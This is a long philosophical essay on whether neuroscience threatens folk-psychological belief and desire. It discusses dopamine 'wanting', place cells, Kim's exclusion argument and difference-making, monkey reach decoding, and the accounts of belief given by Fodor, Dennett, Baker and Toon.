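The research that fits folk psychology least well is about desire. By the 1980s, neuroscientists knew that the brain's dopamine system was central to reward, and most thought dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the place-cell experiments) thought so too, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Berridge began to doubt it after measuring animals' immediate reactions to tastes, which indicate how much the animals like what they are eating.

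According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more, and work harder for food, while blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters the rats' "liking" reactions, and the same seems to be true of people. This counts against the idea that dopamine makes food more pleasant. If it did, raising it should increase enjoyment as well as effort. Berridge attributes "liking" reactions to a much smaller and more fragile circuit, which he describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* as a network of tiny "hedonic hotspots". *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, uses the distinction between motivation and enjoyment to explain how a food can become more tempting without becoming more enjoyable.

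This doesn't clearly contradict folk psychology. People tend to assume that we want things because we expect to like them, but they also know smokers who no longer enjoy smoking. Berridge and Robinson used a similar observation against the theory that dopamine is pleasure. Drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so if the theory were right, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and might get by on less. Nobody thought addiction was like that, so everyday knowledge about desire helped to overturn a theory from neuroscience.

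Churchland's action law faces a more specific problem, because it applies only to desires that work through a belief about how to satisfy them. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they do not mean a desire of this kind. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that ordinary wanting is a desire *that* something be so, whereas "wanting" is an urge that a cue triggers. The strength of this urge depends on what the cue has been paired with in the past and on the current state of the dopamine system.

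Suppose that the woman has given up coffee and doesn't expect to enjoy it, but walks into the café when she smells it from the street. She wanted coffee in the sense that she had an urge for it, but not in the sense that she wished for it on reflection. The friend might have predicted her behaviour wrongly if he relied on what she sincerely told him she wanted, and a change in her dopamine might have altered the urge without changing her considered wishes. This is good evidence that "desire" covers at least two kinds of state, but not much evidence that neither exists. The experiments also provide little evidence about belief.

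### Do the circuits represent anything?

Neuroscientists routinely say that place cells *represent* an animal's location, which seems to imply that the cells have content. Rosenberg replies that the word no longer means in neuroscience what it means in talk about beliefs. He relies on Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) for the newer meaning and accepts the book as an accurate account of how neuroscientists use the term.

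On Shea's account, as Rosenberg describes it, a circuit has a *task function* if it reliably produces some outcome, and natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has stabilized that outcome. Some circuits produce their outcomes by running an algorithm over internal states that have a useful relation to the outside world. The relation may be a correlation, as when certain cells fire mostly while the animal is in the reward zone, or a correspondence in structure. For example, cells for neighbouring places tend to fire one after another as an animal moves, so the order of firing matches the order of the places. An internal state represents something when the circuit uses such a relation to perform its task function.

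On an account of this kind, the mouse on the virtual track made a mistake. It had learned to lick where licking brings sugar water, with the help of cells that fire in the reward zone. When the experimenters activated those cells early, it licked in the wrong place and got nothing. Someone who described every nerve impulse and tongue movement without mentioning the reward zone could not explain why the same firing usually leads to sugar water but this time led to failure. The explanation has to include where the cells normally fire and where the mouse was.

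Rosenberg accepts all this but denies that it makes any cell *about* anything. He points out that Shea sets aside four features of people's thoughts: consciousness, justification for the person who has them, a role in giving reasons to others, and a structure like that of sentences. Rosenberg takes this as a tacit admission that neuroscientists' theories of representation don't support belief.

Rosenberg is right that Shea's account doesn't show that anyone believes a café is open. But he also claims that the brain contains no content of the relevant kind at any level, and setting a feature aside doesn't show that nothing has it. The mouse's location signal, unlike a mere correlation, can be mistaken, because the task it serves sets a standard for getting things right. The signal falls short of a belief, but it is closer to one than Rosenberg allows.

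Rosenberg's own account of the rat is also closer to folk psychology than he suggests. Signals that correlate with location combine with signals in the nucleus accumbens, which stores the results of past rewards and punishments, and together they determine what the rat does. This looks rather like a belief about where things are combining with a desire for some of them. Rosenberg would answer that the signals combine because of their electrical properties, not because one content is relevant to another, but both could be true. A key turns a lock because of its shape, and it has that shape because a locksmith cut it to fit the lock. Similarly, the rat's signals may combine as they do because the food was in that place when the rat was learning.

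Like Churchland, Rosenberg distrusts introspection as evidence for belief, but he argues from an example. Horgan and Tienson ask readers to listen to the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which at first sound like noise. But "to dog" can mean "to follow", so the words can mean that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think that the experience of understanding the words has a content that the experience of hearing them as noise lacked. Rosenberg thinks that only the accompanying mental images differ.

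He may be right that introspection can't settle this, but more changes than the images. Someone who has understood the sentence can say who is following whom, which she couldn't do before. An account that mentions only the images still has to explain how she does it.

### From mice to people

Rosenberg extends his conclusion from rats to people by assuming that nature makes no jumps. The same reasoning would imply that people can't talk, since rats have no language and human speech doesn't seem to depend on a new type of neuron. Some of the features that Shea sets aside, such as giving reasons and having a sentence-like structure, are those we would least expect in a rat, so failing to find them there is little evidence that people lack them.

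Robinson and colleagues cite recordings of neurons with place fields in the human hippocampus, which give some reason to think that people keep track of places as rodents do. But believing that a café is open is different from having a sense of where one is, and nobody has found cells for that belief that an experimenter could switch on.

Defenders of belief have to be just as careful. Each of these experiments measured only one or two simple responses, usually after long training, and most involved only a handful of animals. About half of the sites in MT gave no significant effect. None of the experiments put an animal in Inspector Clouseau's position, with two beliefs that were each enough for the same response. The experiments are decent evidence that changing some inner states from outside has roughly the effects that a change of belief would have, but much weaker evidence that these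 states combine with one another as freely as human beliefs do.

Researchers can already read a monkey's intended reach from its neural activity before it moves, but a proper test on the woman would require changing her neural activity. A surgeon would have to activate whatever cells are normally active when she thinks the café is shut, and then check more than whether she puts on her coat. If the change gave her that belief, she should also tell her friend not to bother going, look for coffee in her own kitchen, and be surprised to see someone come out of the café with a cup. If she had been going only to meet someone on the pavement outside, she should still go.

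## Can a belief be the cause if the neural details do not matter?

Suppose neuroscientists trace the woman's walk to the café back through her muscles and nerves to the state her brain was in as she reached for her coat. Each step follows from the one before by ordinary physiology. If that neural state was enough to set her legs moving, it is hard to see what her belief contributed. The philosopher Eric Marcus describes the same puzzle about someone who raises her hand. Once we follow the physiological process, her intention doesn't seem to be needed.

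### The exclusion argument

Philosophers call this worry the *exclusion argument*, and Jaegwon Kim gave its best-known version. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, sets it out as four claims that cannot all be true. Applied to the walk, they are roughly these:

- The woman's belief depends on the physical state of her brain but is not identical with it.
- Every event, including the walk, has a complete physical explanation.
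- Her belief helps to explain, causally, why she walked.
- An event with one complete causal explanation has no other causal explanation that uses different properties.

Kim gives up the first claim and identifies mental states with physical ones. A dualist can give up the second. Someone who gives up the third can still say that people have beliefs, but only as by-products that never affect behavior. Eliminativists would welcome that result, since a state with no effects is not much like what people mean by a belief.

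The remaining claim is the *exclusion principle*. Its defenders allow an exception for cases like two assassins who shoot the same target at the same moment, but a belief and its realizer are not such a case, because nobody could have the realizer without the belief. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, quotes Kim's complaint that the mental state would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains". List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, find the same principle behind popular arguments against free will, such as the neuroscientist Sam Harris's claim that events in his brain made the choice when he had coffee instead of tea.

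The best reply in counterfactual terms is that the exclusion principle rests on a confusion between being enough for an effect and making a difference to it. The interventionist James Woodward illustrated this reply with recordings from monkeys.

### Reading where a monkey will reach

The recordings come from Richard Andersen's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. In one experiment, monkeys saw a target and a coloured signal. Green meant reach for the target and red meant only look at it, but the monkeys had to wait more than a second before doing either. According to Caltech's *Scientists Find "Good Intentions" in the Brain*, which cells in the posterior parietal cortex became active during the wait depended more on the movement the monkey had to make than on the target's location.

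Musallam, Corneil and colleagues (2004) used signals of this kind in *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*. Caltech's *Neuroscientists Demonstrate New Way to Control Prosthetic Device with Brain Signals* reports that their monkeys moved a cursor on a screen just by thinking about a goal. A program that read individual neurons in the parietal reach region predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The purpose was to help paralysed people. *From thought to action* (Andersen, Aflalo and Kellis, 2019) describes implants that decode a patient's intended movement and use it to control a robotic limb or a computer.

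Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, addresses the exclusion argument, and List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, build on his discussion of the monkeys. They point out that the experimenters recorded each intention as a set of average firing rates, and that very different sequences of spikes can have the same average. If a neuron fires ten times in a second, and we divide that second into a hundred slots with at most one spike in each, the spikes can be arranged in about 17 trillion ways. The monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit could therefore have an enormous number of realizers.

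Suppose the monkey reaches for the fruit. If that exact sequence of spikes had not occurred, another with the same rates would presumably have occurred instead, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. But if the monkey had intended to reach for something else, it would have done so. So the intention made a difference to the reach, while the exact sequence did not, even though that sequence was enough to produce the reach.

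But the experimenters did not test the claim about the exact sequence. They never replaced one sequence with another that had the same average rates to see whether the monkey reached for the same target. A program that reads only average rates must give the same output for both sequences, but the monkey's arm might still move differently. The program was also wrong about a third of the time. That may be only because it had access to very few of the monkey's neurons, but some of the detail lost in averaging could also matter.

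### Red or crimson?

Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires, a condition he calls *proportionality*. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows it a crimson square and it pecks. Crimson is a shade of red, so the square's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck. But saying that the pigeon pecked because the square was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one, which is false.

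A proposed cause can be too vague as well as too specific. List and Menzies imagine a drug that cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more. The possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "She took more than 50 mg" is too vague to be the cause, because she would have stayed ill if she had taken 100 mg. "She took exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have cured her. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference.

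List and Menzies capture both requirements with a pair of counterfactuals. One thing makes a difference to another if:

- whenever the cause is present in a relevantly similar situation, the effect is present; and
- whenever the cause is absent in a relevantly similar situation, the effect is absent.

"More than 50 mg" fails the condition about presence, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the condition about absence.

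This is why the friend can give a better explanation by leaving the neurons out. If he had said that the woman's exact pattern of neural firing caused her walk, he would have implied that she would have stayed at home had one neuron fired a millisecond later. On this account, he may have omitted the neurons because their exact firing made no difference to whether she walked, whereas according to the shorthand argument, the omission is a sign that he is not describing an inner cause.

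### Four firing patterns

A small example shows what the defence depends on. Suppose a monkey can be in any of four neural states, A to D, just before it reaches, and is in A on this occasion. All four count as relevantly similar situations. The last column describes a second monkey, whose brain differs from the first's in one respect.

| Firing pattern | Intention | First monkey reaches | Second monkey reaches |
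|---|---|---|---|
| A (actual) | to reach left | left | left |
| B | to reach left | left | right |
| C | to reach right | right | right |
| D | to reach right | right | right |

The first monkey reaches left whenever it intends to (patterns A and B) and never when it doesn't (C and D), so its intention made the difference. Pattern A is enough for a left reach, but it fails the condition about absence because the monkey would also have reached left with pattern B.

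For the second monkey, the result is reversed. It could have intended to reach left and still reached right, as it does in B, so the intention fails the condition about presence. Pattern A passes both conditions because the monkey reaches left in A and in no other state. To predict this monkey's reach, one would have to know its neural pattern.

List and Menzies call the first monkey's case *realization-insensitive*, meaning that the effect still occurs in some of the closest situations where the same mental state has a different realizer. They prove that a mental state makes a difference and its realizer does not if and only if the mental state meets both conditions and its relation to the effect is realization-insensitive. The mental cause then excludes the neural one, which is the reverse of what Kim worried about.

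The test's results also depend on which situations count as similar. Suppose that for the second monkey, B is a little less like the actual situation than A is, but more like it than C or D. Then the closest situation in which the monkey intends to reach left is the actual one, in which it does reach left, so the intention passes the test. Pattern A also passes, because if A had not occurred, B would have, and the monkey would have reached right. Both are then causes, and the exclusion principle is false for a different reason.

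On Lewis's account, the second monkey's intention would always pass the test, because no other world is as close as the actual one. List and Menzies instead count worlds as equally close if they differ only in ways that don't matter for the question. In their view, scientists who study things like minds usually expect a causal claim to hold even if the physical details change. This seems right, but it doesn't show that brains meet that expectation.

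A belief can be a cause even if it does not have many possible realizers. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism can answer Kim but thinks that Woodward, List and Menzies are distracted by questions about multiple realization. The table partly supports this complaint. If we delete B and D, each intention has a single realizer, and both the intention and pattern A meet the two conditions. Having many realizers can, however, stop a particular neural state from being the difference-maker.

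### Changing a belief without changing the brain

Baumgartner argues that Woodward's theory rules out mental causes. The friend's false phone call was supposed to be an intervention on the woman's belief, so it had to affect the walk only through that belief. But the call can't change her belief without also changing her brain state, which also causes the walk, and does so by a route that doesn't pass through the belief. So the call is not a proper intervention, and nothing else could be, because no belief can change while the brain state it depends on stays the same. Her belief therefore has no effect on the walk under Woodward's 2003 definition of causation.

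Baumgartner's example is a man called Shamus, who is about to ring his investment banker because he thinks speculative assets promise high profits. If we tell him about the credit crunch, his arm relaxes. We would naturally call this an intervention on his belief, but it also changes the state of his brain, which is another cause of the movement.

Baumgartner's argument assumes less than Kim's. It assumes only that the brain state has some effect, whereas Kim assumes that the brain state is enough to cause the movement and that events rarely have two separate sufficient causes.

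Woodward's 2008 paper also contains a different approach, on which a causal claim is ill-defined if the relevant intervention is impossible. Baumgartner replies that this doesn't help a defender of belief, because "Her belief caused the walk" would then be meaningless instead of false.

Eronen adopts a better reply, which is to let the realizer change along with the belief. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, holds that a property can have effects even though it depends on realizing properties and is not identical with them. He thinks it is a mistake to control for the realizers when testing for those effects. Requiring such control would have absurd results outside psychology, since it would also imply that the temperature of a gas does not affect its pressure.

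Weslake describes a more formal way to reach a similar result. Interventionists represent causes with models made up of variables and equations, and they normally require that each variable can be set independently of the others. A belief and its realizer don't meet this requirement, so they can't appear in the same model. But the belief counts as a cause if it is a cause in at least one accurate model, and a model with the belief, the desire and the walk may be enough. Weslake agrees that the best version of interventionism makes the exclusion principle false, though he thinks its reply to one form of the argument exposes a weakness in interventionism itself. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* also defends mental causes, using models it describes as unorthodox.

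The drawback of these replies is that if every experiment that changes a belief also changes its realizer, the result will always be compatible with the view that the realizer alone caused the effect. Baumgartner is right that no intervention could change the belief alone and so separate its effects from the realizer's.

Experimenters can also change the neural state that realizes a belief while leaving the belief as it was. If the woman kept walking to the café through a wide range of neural changes that left her belief intact, and stopped when a change removed it, that would be decent evidence that the belief was what mattered. Someone could still insist that a different neural state caused her behavior each time, but they would then have to explain what all those states had in common. The obvious answer is that each of them realized her belief.

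Kim's more basic objection is that counterfactuals are the wrong way to identify causes. For him, a real cause produces its effect, as one billiard ball moves another, and the two conditions do not capture this. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained clearly what production is. If it just means being sufficient for the effect, then a man's taking birth control pills causes him not to become pregnant. This is a good argument against treating sufficiency as causation, but Kim could reply that he meant something stronger.

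### What makes a neuron fire

In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) think that neuroscientists often work with a picture much like Kim's. When experimenters switch neurons on with light and see an animal eat or run, they naturally say that the neurons "drive" the behaviour, as if each cell pushed the next. Potter and Mitchell argue that this picture leads people to reduce causes in three ways: thinking to neural mechanisms, the whole brain to a few of its parts, and the animal's history to its present state.

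Potter and Mitchell draw the same distinction as List and Menzies between producing an effect and making a difference to it. When a ball breaks a window, the ball's movement produces the break, but the strength of the glass also makes a difference. People rarely mention the glass because its strength is an ordinary, fixed property of windows. In a brain, the corresponding conditions are not fixed. Whether a neuron fires depends on the strengths of its synapses and its current electrical state, which together set what the neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse calls its *criteria* for firing. If the criteria change, the same input may no longer make the neuron fire. Potter and Mitchell add that a signal crossing a synapse does not transfer energy from one cell to the next as one billiard ball does to another.

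Their account of criteria helps explain how a brain could be like the first monkey's. Some neurons fire when enough spikes arrive within a certain period. Such a neuron responds the same way to a huge number of different spike sequences, so the exact timing makes no difference further along. Other neurons respond only to inputs with a particular timing, and if one of those controlled the monkey's arm, two sequences with the same average rate could lead to different reaches. So whether a causal relation is realization-insensitive depends partly on what the next neurons respond to, which neuroscientists can investigate.

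Potter and Mitchell also claim that causation in the brain depends on what its patterns of activity mean to the animal. They need a further argument for this, because an eliminativist can accept everything they say about synapses and thresholds without agreeing that meaning has any role.

### Which patterns belong together?

List and Menzies accept that it is an empirical question whether a mental state is the difference-maker for an action. They suggest that psychologists can answer it by finding out whether people act when they have the mental state and don't act when they lack it. But psychological experiments alone can't show that the neural realizer makes no difference, because showing that requires varying the realizer.

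Some experiments on monkeys and mice come close to doing this. The current Newsome and colleagues used very probably did not make a monkey's neurons fire in the exact sequence that moving dots would have caused, but it shifted the monkey's choices in much the same way. This suggests that the exact sequence often doesn't matter. But Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the hippocampal region CA1 relies on the timing of spikes. If they are right, that region may be more like the second monkey's brain. The answer could well differ between brain regions and between mental states.

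Even for the first monkey, an eliminativist can say that the table proves less than it seems to. A and B might have the same average firing rates, and then "had these firing rates" would pass both conditions just as well as "intended to reach left". Proportionality would favour a broad neural description over a narrow one, but not a mental description over a neural one. The defender can answer that the firing rates may simply be the monkey's intention, described in neural terms. That answer is reasonable, but it needs evidence that those rates do the other things an intention should do, such as making the monkey try another route if something blocks its hand.

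So the reply to Kim works only if neural patterns sort into stable groups that match the ones folk psychology picks out. This is easier to imagine with an intention to reach than with a belief, because an intention usually leads to one kind of action. The patterns that realize the woman's belief would all have to lead her to walk to the café if she wanted coffee, to stay at home if she didn't, and to tell a neighbour that the café was open. If some of them led her to go out for coffee but tell the neighbour that the café was shut, the friend would be treating very different states as one belief, not just leaving out details.

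## Must a belief be a state inside the head?

Philosophers who agree that people have beliefs disagree about how much having a belief requires of the brain, and therefore about which results of the surgeon's experiment would show that the woman never believed the café was open. Jerry Fodor's view requires the most, so it is the easiest to refute.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor held that someone who believes something has a sentence-like representation of it in her brain, in the language of thought rather than in English. The arrangement of the sentence's parts matters. The belief that the owner likes the waiter and the belief that the waiter likes the owner have the same parts in different positions. A desire is a sentence of the same kind, but it plays a different role in guiding what she does.

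This explains how a brain could obey something like Churchland's inference law. A simple machine can find two strings of the form "P" and "if P then Q" and write down "Q". It only has to recognize their shapes, but it will never derive a falsehood from truths. If the woman's brain works like this, she can conclude that walking to the café will get her coffee without any part of her brain having to understand the sentences.

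Fodor's view also predicts that if the surgeon could erase the sentence about the café being open, the woman would stop doing whatever depended on it. Blocking only the part that stands for the café should impair all her thoughts about the café but not her thoughts about the bakery. As Pylyshyn's comparison with a computer suggests, failing to find the sentences in the brain's wiring would not refute Fodor. But if a finished psychology did not need them at any level, beliefs as he conceived them would not exist. He said the collapse of common-sense psychology could be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

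Patricia Churchland doubted that anyone would find sentences among the brain's firing rates and spreading activation. Dennett replied that showing Fodor is mistaken is an odd way to try to refute folk psychology. That seems fair, since the woman's friend has probably never considered whether her beliefs are structured like sentences.

### The recent case for a language of thought

Fodor may still have been right about how people think. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the evidence for a language of thought has grown stronger since his 1975 defence of it. They describe six properties that such a language tends to have:

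- *Separate parts.* In the phrase "pink square", one can delete "square" and keep "pink". In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- *Roles that are independent of what fills them.* John is the same John in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", although he loves in one and is loved in the other.
- *Predication.* Applying "smokes" to John yields something true or false. A map can be more or less accurate, but it usually doesn't have this structure.
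- *Logical symbols*, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- *Use in automatic inference*, without help from a spoken language.
- *Abstract content.* A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

They expect the six properties to occur together, so that finding some makes the others more likely, but they don't require all six. They look for the properties mostly where thought seems least like language: in the perception of objects, in quick intuitive judgments, and in infants and animals. They argue that if the properties occur together even there, we should expect them in much of the mind. They accept that the mind also uses other formats, including images.

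Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, examines three of the six properties: separate parts, independent roles and logical symbols. He argues that in each case the hypothesis predicts human thinking poorly, and that it better describes how people ought to think than how they do. Hartshorne and his co-authors, who are more sympathetic to the hypothesis, accept that people have language-like representations but deny that anyone can understand these apart from the other things a mind uses. They attribute the renewed opposition to the hypothesis to neural networks. Other commentators regard the hypothesis as a useful simplification of brain mechanisms that don't fully fit it.

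The flexible definition makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. If no single property is essential, a critic who shows that some kind of thinking lacks one of them has not refuted much. The evidence also makes Fodor's view of belief more credible but does not show that it is true, because a visual system could represent a square's colour and shape with separate symbols even if nothing in the brain corresponded to the belief that a café is open.

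### Liars and actors

*In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) treats folk psychology as a purely functional theory, one that describes what beliefs and desires do and leaves open what they are made of. Jackson and Pettit point out that such a theory can still be false of something, as it is of the Taj Mahal, where nothing does what beliefs do. But they think we have unusually strong evidence that it is true of people, since it requires only that something in us fills certain roles.

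The woman can behave as if she has a belief about the café without having it, as liars and actors do. Suppose she believes the café is open but tells her neighbour that it is shut, because she wants the last free table. She has said just what she would say if she believed it was shut. Or suppose she is acting in a film. She walks up to the café, frowns at the door and goes home, though she knows the place is open.

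We can usually find such people out by watching for longer. When the neighbour leaves, the liar heads for the café, and when filming stops, the actor goes in and orders. But an actor could be so dedicated that she stays in character for the rest of her life, whatever anyone says or offers her. She would behave exactly like someone who really thinks the café is shut, in every situation we could arrange from outside. As far as any observer can tell, the same behaviour-level counterfactuals would then be true of both.

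The actor and the sincere woman behave the same way, but the causes differ. The actor stays out because she wants to play the part and has worked out what her character would do. If a surgeon removed that wish and left the rest of her mind alone, she would go in for coffee. The sincere woman has no such wish. So if beliefs are states that fill certain roles, a change to the brain can reveal a difference that no conversation would.

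Such an account is still much less demanding than Fodor's. The states need not be sentences or sit in separate places. The woman may have something like a map of her neighbourhood, which serves as hundreds of beliefs about what is where. Churchland would object that his alchemist could also describe "mercury" by its role and declare it real. But the role he gives it is little more than a list of how metals look and react. The woman's belief has to be a state that combines with whatever she wants, and with many of her other beliefs, to produce behaviour that nobody has listed in advance. Experimenters could find that no state plays this role.

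### Bars in the noise

For Dennett, a system can have beliefs without having a separate inner state to match each one. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and assume it will act rationally.

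Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that this last stance assumes little about a system's internal workings. Dennett imagined two robots that imitate a person called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely copy Mary's. The other, Sally, has a quite different program that only gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Sally may respond more slowly or make different slips, but an observer can predict the ordinary actions of all three equally well by ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to them.

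Stich objects that Dennett sometimes made beliefs sound like fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) instead defends what he calls a "mild realism". He starts with a printed picture of ten rows of ninety dots each. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars.

The simplest way to send someone this picture is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or 900 yes-or-no answers. Stating the rule for the bars takes far fewer. If the printer gets nine dots wrong, we can state the rule and then list the exceptions. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so the nine exceptions add only about 90 bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

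The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions one at a time takes about 2,250 bits, which is worse than the plain list. A more efficient code can still reduce the total to roughly 730 bits plus the rule, so the bars are real but faint. If a coin toss decides whether to reverse each dot, the bars disappear and knowing the rule no longer helps.

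People often don't want an exact copy. If a quarter of the dots break the rule, someone who follows it to bet on the colour of each dot will still be right about three times in four. At even odds, he will make a good deal of money. Dennett remarks that he would go broke if the bars were an illusion. Dennett thinks people use belief and desire this way. The friend ignores almost everything in the woman's brain and puts up with some mistakes because he can predict most of her morning from a couple of sentences.

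Fodor could accept all this and add that there must be a clean pattern in her brain, like the program that printed the bars before the noise spoiled them. Dennett answers with a second set of pictures, in which he scattered black dots thickly around five centres, with no edges anywhere. Then a program repeatedly picked a few neighbouring dots and gave them whichever colour most of them already had. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no rule about bars had produced them. Dennett and Churchland both suspect that language has a similar effect on thought. People have to report a complicated state of mind in separate words, so what they believe looks more definite than it is.

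In an earlier example from Dennett, the designer of a chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and useful to anyone playing against the rival program, but no line of that program contained the instruction. The habit came from many lines working together, so someone who wanted to change it would not have learned from the remark which lines to change. The friend is in roughly the same position with the surgeon, and this doesn't suggest that the friend is wrong about the woman.

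### Two patterns in one person

Dennett thinks that when two people predict someone well using different sets of beliefs and desires, there may be no deeper fact about which set is really hers. Suppose two acquaintances, Brown and Jones, ascribe slightly different sets to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well in the long run, and their predictions mostly agree, but sometimes they differ, even over whether she will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that Ella would order the steak instead of the lobster.

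He still thinks some interpretations are wrong, including any that require the interpreter to invent ever stranger beliefs to save a theory. He does not deny that a close look at Ella's brain just before she acted would have favoured Brown, but he says that anyone who used those details would no longer be predicting what she does from her beliefs.

This is the least comfortable part of Dennett's view, because it implies that some counterfactuals about belief have no settled answer. Brown might say that a phone call would have persuaded Ella, and Jones that it would not. Whether she would pick up the phone is a plain fact, but there may be no further fact about whether Brown was right about her beliefs. Most people would think one of them had understood her better. Dennett could reply that this is usually so, and that his view requires only that a tie be possible.

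The choice of pattern need not be arbitrary, though. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects Dennett's idea with computational neuroscience and argues that we can understand learning about our surroundings as extracting real patterns from what we sense. If that is right, children may learn to see beliefs in other people because the pattern is there to learn.

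### Beliefs of the whole person

Lynne Rudder Baker, who called her view *practical realism*, rejected the assumption that beliefs must be brain states if they exist at all. On her account, the woman's belief that the café is open consists in the truth of certain counterfactuals about what she, as a whole person, would do, say and think in various circumstances. For example, she would tell a tourist that the café was open, be surprised to find the door locked, and set off if she wanted coffee. She needs a working brain for all this, but no state of her brain has to *be* the belief.

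Having a belief is comparable to being in debt. A person's debt can be why she sold her car. It would be silly to search her body for the debt, or to conclude from not finding it that she owed nothing. On Baker's account, beliefs are as real as debts, and a person's beliefs don't depend on anyone choosing to interpret her in a certain way.

Lying is less of a problem for Baker than for someone who equates belief with outward behaviour, because she also counts what a person would think. When the woman tells her neighbour that the café is shut, she is thinking about the free table inside. This means Baker cannot define belief without mentioning other mental states, and she did not try to. An eliminativist who doubts that there are any thoughts will find this unhelpful, but Baker would say that an account of belief doesn't have to satisfy someone who doubts every mental state at once.

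### Pretending that people have beliefs

Adam Toon also thinks that talk of beliefs picks out patterns in behaviour, but he is a *mental fictionalist*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people engage in a kind of make-believe when they ascribe beliefs. A child who says that her doll is crying is not making a mistake about dolls. Similarly, the friend speaks as if the woman had representations inside her, and in doing so says something useful about what the woman does. This is supposed to be more like saying that someone has a broken heart, which no medical finding could refute, than like saying that a demon has possessed him.

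One problem is that people don't seem to be pretending when they talk about beliefs. If a defence lawyer argued that her client could not have acted on the beliefs the prosecution described, because beliefs aren't real and don't cause anything, the court would find the argument absurd. Perhaps people pretend without realizing it, but it is hard to see how.

William Ramsey, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and helped develop the argument about Network A, raises a deeper objection. Pretending that a doll is crying seems to require a thought about a crying doll. If there are no thoughts, it is unclear how anyone could pretend anything, including that people have thoughts. Treating ghosts as fictions doesn't raise this problem, because pretending that there is a ghost doesn't require a ghost.

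Toon answers by explaining pretence as a social practice with rules, which makes pretending a form of behaviour. Children playing shop might count as pretending that leaves are money because of what they accept as payment and what they would correct each other for. This is a promising start, but Ramsey doubts that behaviour alone can distinguish someone who ascribes a belief as a fiction from someone who means it literally. Both would say the same words and make the same predictions. The case of the dedicated actor raises much the same difficulty.

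### Could anything in her brain count against it?

The table lists three findings that neuroscientists might report after studying the woman thoroughly, and what each account implies about whether she believes the café is open.

| Account | Her brain contains nothing like a sentence, at any level | No state, however spread out, does all the jobs of the belief | Nothing she would do, say or think fits the belief |
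|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | no belief | no belief | probably no belief |
| Jackson and Pettit | may still believe it | no belief | no belief |
| Dennett | may still believe it | may still believe it | no belief |
| Baker | may still believe it | may still believe it | no belief |
| Toon | only pretence anyway | only pretence anyway | the pretence is useless |

Critics think the entries in the middle of this table are too convenient for Dennett and Baker. If hardly anything in the woman's brain could show that she lacks the belief, it is hard to see how the belief could explain why her legs moved. Stich notes that taking the intentional stance commits someone only to there being *some* mechanism that produces behaviour we can generally predict from that stance. "She went because she believed it was open" then begins to sound as empty as the claim by the doctor in Molière's play that opium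 makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Dennett replies that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a cause, since changing the pattern changes what happens next. He imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more New Yorkers who read it will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what passers-by take the sign to mean is an intervention in the ordinary sense, and it will make more difference than changing the colour or typeface.

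It is a decent reply to the complaint about opium. The doctor explains one fact by repeating it, whereas the woman's belief connects her walk with what she would tell a tourist, how she would react to a locked door, and where she would go to avoid a noisy room. But it doesn't answer the whole objection, because an eliminativist already accepts that signs and phone calls affect behaviour in this way and wants to know what the belief contributes inside the person.

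Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a more helpful answer with what they call *program explanation*. Suppose a closed flask cracks as the water in it boils. Particular molecules struck the glass hard enough to break it, but the boiling also explains the crack, because it more or less guaranteed that some molecules or other would do so. The woman's belief could work in the same way. Given her desire for coffee, it ensures that her brain will be in one of the many states that get her to the café, and the particular state her brain is in causes her to go there.

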